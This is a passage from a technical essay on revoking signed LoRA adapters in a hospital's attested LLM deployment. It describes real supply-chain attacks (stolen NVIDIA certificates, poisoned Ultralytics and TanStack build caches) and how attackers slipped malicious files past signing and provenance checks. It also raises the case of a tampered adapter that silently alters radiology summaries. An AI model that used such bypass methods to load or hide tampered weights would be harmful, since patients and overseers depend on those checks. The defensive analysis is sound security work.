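With an expiry of 45 days, an adapter signed on 1 March stops loading on 15 April. If the hospital releases all 40 adapters on the first of each month, the loader accepts between 40 and 80 files at any time, compared with 480 after a year without an expiry. The loader needs a clock that the cloud company can't set back, but a VM often takes the date from its host when it starts. The loader could instead ask a time server that signs its replies, and include a random number in the request so that a saved reply can't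 be reused. The expiry date also has to apply to adapters already in memory, or a server that never restarts could use the March file all year.

Like Azure's fragment rules, these limits do not stop a thief who has the release key. The evaluation would be harder to forge if the test team signed it with a separate key, kept on a machine that the release staff cannot use.

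## Stolen keys, misused build systems and revocation

A thief who copies the hospital's release key can sign adapters on any computer, and a loader that trusts the key will accept them. The harm depends on how soon someone notices the theft and how quickly the key's revocation reaches the machines. Software publishers have faced similar attacks. Thieves took NVIDIA's signing keys in 2022, and in 2024 an attacker used the build system of Ultralytics, which makes a popular computer-vision library, to publish malicious releases.

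### NVIDIA's expired certificates

NVIDIA learned of an intrusion on 23 February 2022, according to a company statement quoted in TechTarget's *Hackers using stolen Nvidia certificates to sign malware* (2022). The intruders, a group called LAPSUS$, then published stolen data that included two code-signing certificates. Such a certificate, issued by a certificate authority, ties a company's name to a public key. The private keys must have leaked too, because malware signed with them appeared a day later, according to ThreatDown's *Stolen Nvidia certificates used to sign malware* (2022).

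Both certificates had expired. According to NVIDIA's *Security Notice* (2022), one was valid from September 2011 to September 2014 and the other from 27 July 2015 to 26 July 2018. Windows normally rejects programs signed with expired certificates, but it made an exception for drivers, the programs that let the operating system control a device. If a graphics driver stopped loading on the day its certificate expired, the computer might stop working.

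A trusted timestamp, which is an outside service's signed statement that a signature existed at a certain time, solves most of this problem. It lets Windows accept a driver that NVIDIA signed in 2013 and refuse one that a thief signed in 2022, even though both carry the same certificate. ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* explains that Windows required a timestamp for newer certificates but not for those issued before 29 July 2015. NVIDIA's second certificate was issued two days before that date.

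Microsoft's *Driver Signing Policy* uses the same date, 29 July 2015. From version 1607 of Windows 10, new drivers needed a signature from Microsoft's developer portal, but drivers signed with a certificate issued before that date were exempt. The exemption did not limit when the driver could be signed.

The two certificates were also hard to revoke. ThreatDown says that only the issuing authority can revoke a certificate, and does so only if the compromise happened before the certificate expired. Microsoft could still have made every Windows machine distrust them, but this might have blocked genuine NVIDIA drivers. Instead, a Microsoft executive published guidance on how administrators could restrict which NVIDIA drivers their machines load.

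The exemption stayed in place for years. Cisco Talos' *Old certificate, new signature* describes attackers who used it to deploy thousands of malicious drivers signed with old certificates and forged dates. Microsoft blocked the certificates that Cisco Talos reported, but it began to remove the general exemption only with the April 2026 Windows update, by which time every certificate in the old programme had expired (Waxman, 2026, *Advancing Windows driver security*).

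Even now, each machine spends 100 hours of use and several restarts in an evaluation mode before the block starts. This mode only records what would have been blocked. If an affected driver loads during that time, the counters go back to zero, according to Microsoft's *The Windows Driver Policy*. The reset avoids breaking a machine that depends on an old printer. As described, though, it could also let a malicious driver that loads at every start postpone the block on the machine it has infected.

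### Which Ultralytics releases had valid provenance

Ultralytics publishes its library through PyPI, the main public index of Python packages. A GitHub workflow built each release and signed an attestation for it. On PyPI, an attestation is a signed statement of which workflow published a file, and is unrelated to TEE hardware. In December 2024, PyPI distributed four malicious releases that secretly mined cryptocurrency on victims' computers. The times below come from Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024), and the route and provenance of each release come from PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024).

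| Release | Published (UTC) | Available for | How the attacker published it | Valid provenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3.41 | 4 December, 20:51 | 12 h 24 min | Through the project's own workflow | Yes |
| 8.3.42 | 5 December, 12:47 | 1 h | Through the project's own workflow | Yes |
| 8.3.45 | 7 December, 01:41 | 8 h 27 min | Directly, with an old upload token | None |
| 8.3.46 | 7 December, 02:27 | 7 h 42 min | Directly, with an old upload token | None |

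For the first two releases, the attacker planted altered files in a cache that the workflow read during the build. The public source code stayed clean. The workflow then built, signed and published the result as usual.

Ultralytics' chief executive said that the attack had "bypassed PyPI provenance signing". William Woodruff of Trail of Bits, the security company that helped build PyPI's attestations, disagreed. *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning* (Gooding, 2024) quotes his reply that the workflow had produced valid attestations and PyPI had verified them. The attestations also helped the investigators by providing a signed time and the exact source version. Since that source was clean, the attacker must have changed something during the build.

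About 36 hours after PyPI removed the second release, the attacker returned with an upload token, a long-lived password for publishing packages. Ultralytics had switched to short-lived credentials but had never revoked the old token. The attacker could not use the token to sign as the workflow, so the last two releases had no attestations and matched no activity in the source repository.

A client that required an attestation from the Ultralytics workflow would therefore have refused 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 but installed 8.3.41 and 8.3.42. Few clients could require attestations at the time. Gooding reports that only 9% of the 360 most-downloaded packages offered them for their latest release, so a missing attestation looked normal.

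People noticed the attack because the mining was conspicuous. Google's Colab service blocked a user's account for it within three hours of the first release, and other users complained that their processors were running at 100%. An adapter that dropped the word "no" from one in fifty radiology reports would not draw attention this way.

### Correct provenance for malicious packages in 2026

In May 2026, an attacker again poisoned a build cache, in this case to compromise TanStack, a set of widely used JavaScript packages. This time, the planted code also took the workflow's short-lived identity token from the build machine's memory while the job ran. The attacker used the token to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages. The wider campaign reached more than 170 packages, including some under the name of the AI company Mistral.

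SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) explains that every attestation named the right repository, workflow and branch, so a customer who checked all three would still have installed the malware. The clue was that both workflow runs that published the packages had failed, and a failed run should not publish anything. Standard tools do not check whether a package came from a failed run. heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack* (2026) reports that an outside researcher found the packages after 20 minutes.

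Short-lived credentials had removed the risk posed by a forgotten token like Ultralytics's, but they did not help against code already inside the build. SLSA's third build level addresses this by requiring that one build cannot alter another's cache and that build steps cannot reach the signing credentials. The JavaScript registry's own provenance meets only the second level, which requires neither. According to SLSA, a platform at the third level would have stopped this route. Reaching that level on GitHub currently requires a shared workflow that someone else controls, so users have to trust that person.

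Isolation doesn't help if the attacker changes the source. On 1 June 2026, someone used a Red Hat employee's stolen GitHub account to push code that no one had reviewed, and Red Hat's pipeline built at least 32 malicious packages from it. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, notes that the packages' provenance was accurate, since the pipeline had built them. A policy that also required signed evidence of code review, which newer versions of SLSA can record, would probably have blocked them.

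Anthropic's loader design and Tinfoil's release workflow both depend on a build system that signs, so they would be exposed to this kind of attack. The hospital would also be exposed if it let an automated job sign its adapters.

### What a log shows, and to whom

Driver signing in 2022 required no public log, so NVIDIA could not list the files that strangers had signed in its name and learned of them only when researchers found samples. By contrast, according to PyPI's *Security model and considerations*, PyPI rejects any attestation that lacks proof of entry in two Sigstore logs, one for the certificates Sigstore issues and one for the signatures people make with them.

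For the hospital, the value of such a log depends on what the attacker controls and whether the loader insists on an entry.

| What the attacker has | What the log contains | How the hospital could notice |
|---|---|---|
| The release key, with a loader that needs no log entry | Nothing | By finding the file or its effects |
| The release key, with a loader that demands an entry | An entry for a release that no one at the hospital made | By comparing entries with its own release records |
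| Control of the build workflow | An entry with the right workflow and repository | By comparing hashes taken before and after the build |
| An old upload password | Nothing | By treating an unsigned upload as an alarm |

A thief can use a stolen signing key secretly only if the loader accepts signatures without log entries. If the loader requires log entries, someone at the hospital, or a program, still has to compare each new entry with the release calendar to catch misuse, because an outsider could not tell a thief's entry from a genuine one.

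That comparison is weaker against a misused build system, because the attacker can wait for a scheduled release. On the first of the month, the hospital expects 40 log entries and gets 40, even though the attacker altered one of the files, a radiology adapter, during packaging. To catch this, the training machine could record the hash of each finished adapter before the file enters the build system, and staff could compare it with the logged hash. This check would not catch an attacker who had altered the training data.

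For ordinary software, SLSA suggests having independent parties rebuild each release and compare the results. Training a model twice on the same data often does not give bit-identical weights, so the hospital could use this method much more easily for its loader than for its adapters.

### Lists of refused files

Once staff find a bad adapter, the quickest response is to add its hash to a signed list of refused files, which leaves the other 479 adapters working. The loader downloads the list every hour and checks each file against it.

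This is enough for the March radiology adapter, which was an honest mistake, but it fails against a thief who still has the key. The thief can change one weight slightly, which gives the adapter a new hash without changing its behaviour, and sign it again, so the new file is not on the list. Cisco Talos makes a related complaint that Microsoft's list of blocked drivers concentrates on vulnerable drivers rather than malicious ones.

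### Revoking the key behind 480 files

Revoking the key blocks every future variant, but it also blocks the 480 adapters the hospital signed itself, including the 40 in current use. A machine that restarts that night will therefore have no adapters.

The hospital can sign the 40 current files again with a new key, which takes minutes. However, the loader has to accept that key, and if the approved keys are fixed in the measured image, adding one means a new image and new reference values on 300 laptops. The hospital can avoid this by generating a spare key at the start, putting its public half in the image and locking the private half in a safe. Separate keys for the 40 departments would also help, since revoking one would then affect only 12 files.

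Trusted timestamps can keep the earlier signatures valid. Suppose the thief copied the key at midnight on 5 December and staff discovered this on 15 December. The hospital publishes a rule that signatures from this key count only if an outside service timestamped them before 5 December. All 480 files pass, because the hospital signed the last batch on 1 December, and everything the thief signed fails. Without the rule, the thief's files would pass as well.

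The cut-off has to be the date of the theft. If staff used 15 December, the day they discovered it, ten days of the thief's signatures would stay valid. If they cannot establish when the theft happened, they have to pick an earlier date and accept the loss of some genuine signatures. If the theft had happened on 25 November, the signatures on the 440 older files would stay valid, but the 40 December files, which are the ones in use, would need new signatures. Staff should check those 40 files before re-signing them, since a thief with access to the key may also have had access to the files.

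The loader must not take the date from the signer's own computer, because a thief can set that clock to any day. Timestamps also keep faulty files valid along with good ones. The faulty March adapter is genuine and old, so it passes the check and still needs an entry on the list of refused files.

### Short-lived certificates

Sigstore issues short-lived certificates, so a signer can discard each private key after use. If it does, an intruder who copies the signing computer's disk a week later finds no usable signing key.

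The Ultralytics and TanStack attackers did not need an old key, because the pipelines they used could get a new certificate on every run. To revoke its own pipeline, the hospital would remove the workflow's identity from the loader's approved list, or refuse signatures logged between two dates. It would also have to delete any older publishing method, which Ultralytics failed to do.

A signed file can still be accepted after its short-lived certificate expires. A verifier checks whether the certificate was valid at the time of signing, and the file keeps passing that check for as long as anyone keeps the log entry. An adapter that a misused pipeline signed in one ten-minute window would still load a year later unless the hospital withdrew it some other way.

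### Endorsements that expire

Project Oak, Google's open-source project for building attested services, makes approval temporary. The publisher signs an endorsement, a short statement containing a program's hash and the approval's start and end dates. The verifier requires a current endorsement as well as a matching measurement. To withdraw a program, the publisher can stop issuing endorsements for it.

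For adapters, this differs from an expiry date in the adapter's own signed statement because the hospital can renew the approval without changing the file. With seven-day endorsements, the March adapter would stop loading within 168 hours of the last renewal. The hospital would need about 40 × 52 = 2,080 endorsements a year, so a program would probably sign them.

That program becomes a target because whoever controls it can issue a ten-year endorsement for a malicious adapter, unless the loader refuses any endorsement with a term longer than, say, eight days. If the program breaks and no one repairs it for a week, the endorsements for every adapter in the hospital expire, including the good ones. Shorter terms withdraw a bad file sooner but leave less time to repair a broken signer.

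### Minimum versions

Raising the minimum version retires old releases in one step, as Azure does for policy fragments, but a thief who can sign files can give them a high version number. If the loader downloads the minimum while running and saves it to disk, the cloud company can restore an older copy of the disk and restart the machine. A minimum of 7 for radiology could then drop back to 3. To prevent this, the loader has to fetch the minimum at each start and load nothing until that succeeds. Apple seems to avoid stored numbers on its own chips by having each node request a new signature.

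### Threshold signing and key rotation in The Update Framework

The Update Framework is an open specification for distributing software updates, designed on the assumption that attackers will eventually get some of the keys. It divides the signing among four files, which for the hospital could work like this:

| File | What it contains | Where the hospital keeps the keys |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The public keys for all four files, and how many of them must sign each one | Offline, with several people |
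| Targets | The names and hashes of the 40 current adapters | With the release staff |
| Snapshot | The current version number of the targets file | On a server |
| Timestamp | The hash of the current snapshot, with an expiry date perhaps a day away | On a server |

The loader starts with a copy of the root file inside its measured image. Before loading an adapter, it does the following:

1. It looks for newer root files and applies them one at a time.
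2. It downloads the timestamp file, and refuses it if it has expired or has a lower version number than the last one.
3. It checks the snapshot against the timestamp, and the targets file against the snapshot.
4. It hashes the adapter and looks for the hash in the targets file.

The targets file lists pinned hashes, and the hospital can replace the file without changing the measurement. The March adapter is no longer listed, so the loader rejects it even though the hospital once signed for it.

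The root file can require several signatures on the targets file, a rule known as threshold signing. If each of three keys has a 5% chance of being stolen in a year, and the thefts are independent, the chance that thieves get at least two is about 0.7%. Keys stored on the same build server can be stolen together, so they count as one key. If the threshold is two and two of the signers are programs that approve whatever the build produces, a poisoned build gets both signatures, so at least one required signature needs to come from a signer that checks something the build system cannot change.

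When a thief steals a release key, the root key holders sign a new root file without it. The new file needs enough signatures from the old root keys and enough from the new ones, so an attacker cannot introduce keys by publishing a file signed only with those keys. The loader replaces the stolen key at its next update, and no laptop needs a new reference value.

A thief who has the server keys can publish a timestamp file with a very large version number, which would make the loader reject all the hospital's genuine files as older. Key rotation also fixes this, because under the specification clients discard their saved version numbers once the root file replaces those keys.

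The root keys have no such remedy. If three of five must sign, a thief who steals three keys can remove the hospital from its own system, and if the hospital loses three, it can no longer change the root. Either way, the hospital has to build a new image with a new root file and send new reference values to every laptop.

Rotation also changes what a verifier learns. Microsoft's policy for approving programs on company computers is a small-scale example. Several of its certificate authorities expire in 2025 and 2026, and Windows automatically extends rules that name one of them to its successor, according to Microsoft's *Windows support for the Application Control for Business new CA handling logic*. Administrators need not edit the policy, so it still names only the old authority. Similarly, a laptop that checks the hospital's loader gets a measurement that identifies the first root file,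 but the keys now in force may all be different.

### A host that withholds the update

All these methods except refusing to renew require the loader to receive new information, and the cloud company carries its network traffic. The company can't forge a signed list, but it can drop the connection, which from inside the VM looks the same as an ordinary network failure.

If the loader keeps using the last list it received, a revoked key works for as long as the host blocks newer lists. It is safer to give each list an expiry date and have the loader refuse to load anything after that date. The Update Framework does this with its timestamp file. If the file expires after one day, a host that blocks updates can keep a revoked key usable for at most one day, provided that the loader gets the time from a source the host cannot set back.

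A host with an accomplice who holds the server keys could keep the loader out of date for longer, by blocking the new root file while letting through timestamp files the accomplice has freshly signed. The loader would not detect that it is out of date until the old root file expires. Root files often last for months, because renewing them means gathering the key holders.

The best defence is probably the laptops' separate route to the hospital's network. The loader can include its list's version number in its attestation. A laptop that has just received the current version number, 900, from a hospital server can then refuse a machine still on 876.

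### Up to 265 hours

The hospital can estimate its worst case. In this example, the signer policy has one key, and the loader records each adapter's hash. The hospital runs a service that checks each machine's evidence on behalf of the laptops. The service fetches the revocation list every hour and rejects any machine that has loaded a file signed with a revoked key. Each laptop keeps a positive result for 24 hours to save time.

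| Hour | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The thief copies the key, and with help from someone at the cloud company gets a malicious adapter loaded |
| 240 | Staff discover the theft and publish the revocation |
| Just before 241 | The checking service, still using the old list, passes the machine for one more laptop |
| 241 | The service fetches the new list and begins to reject the machine |
| Just before 265 | That laptop's saved result expires |

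The limit is 240 + 1 + 24 = 265 hours, or just over 11 days. A typical laptop would stop sooner, after about 252 hours, because its saved result would on average be half used up.

Discovery accounts for 91% of the total. Checking the list every minute would save less than an hour, and keeping saved results for only one hour would reduce the total to 242 hours. If the loader required log entries and someone at the hospital read them daily, discovery might take 24 hours and the total would be 49 hours.

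A host that blocks the loader's own updates does not extend the 265 hours here, because the checking service gets its list over the hospital's network. But the service has to check the recorded adapters. If the service compared only the launch measurement, the machine would keep passing indefinitely.

### The same theft under hash pinning

With pinned hashes, the thief can't use the stolen release key to get an adapter loaded. The loader doesn't check signatures, and the hash of the thief's adapter is not on the list, so the exposure is zero hours. The hospital should still replace the key if it is used for anything else.

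The thief would have to gain the ability to change the pinned hashes. In a system like Tinfoil's, that means taking over an account or workflow that can edit the configuration and publish a release. The thief could then publish a release that includes the hash of a malicious adapter. It would have a genuine Sigstore certificate and log entry, like the first two malicious Ultralytics releases.

If the laptops hold the exact digest of the approved release, they refuse the new machine, so the thief can take the service offline but cannot get any prompts. If they accept any current release from the hospital's repository, they connect to the new machine. Under Tinfoil's default limit, a replaced release can pass as current for up to seven days. If discovery again comes at hour 240, the exposure could reach 240 + 168 = 408 hours, plus another 24 hours if the laptops save results.

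That is longer than the 265 hours under a signer policy, but the attack is also easier to see, because the changed configuration is public, the measurement is new, and the service has to restart. A malicious hot swap under a signer policy involves none of these, so 240 hours is probably a pessimistic guess for a changed pin, at least if someone at the hospital is notified of each release.

### Files already in memory

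Most of these checks happen when a file loads. An adapter already in use stays loaded after its hash is added to the revocation list, its signing key loses approval or its endorsement expires, unless the loader is written to check again. The loader should compare every loaded file with each new list and unload any that no longer passes.

If the server keeps the adapter's two thin matrices apart from the base model, it can unload the adapter by simply discarding them. If it has merged them into the base weights, it can subtract BA from W', but rounding errors may leave the result slightly different from the original W. Reloading the base model avoids this. The server should also clear any saved intermediate results that it computed with the bad adapter.

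The hospital's laptops cannot inspect the machine's memory, but they can check the loader's record. If the loader records removals as well as loads in a runtime register, the laptops can check both, though the hospital still has to trust that the loader's code actually removed the adapter. On an AMD machine without such registers, the loader can report a hash of its current adapter list instead.

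A restart gives stronger evidence. The new VM's registers start from zero, so if the loader records every file and the bad adapter's hash is absent, that adapter has not been in the new VM's memory. Restarting a large server may mean 15 minutes of downtime for the hospital, which seems acceptable after a theft.

Staff should save the old machine's event log and one last attestation before shutting it down, because the restart erases the register. The hospital will need these records to work out when the malicious adapter was in use, and so which patients' summaries a doctor has to read again.
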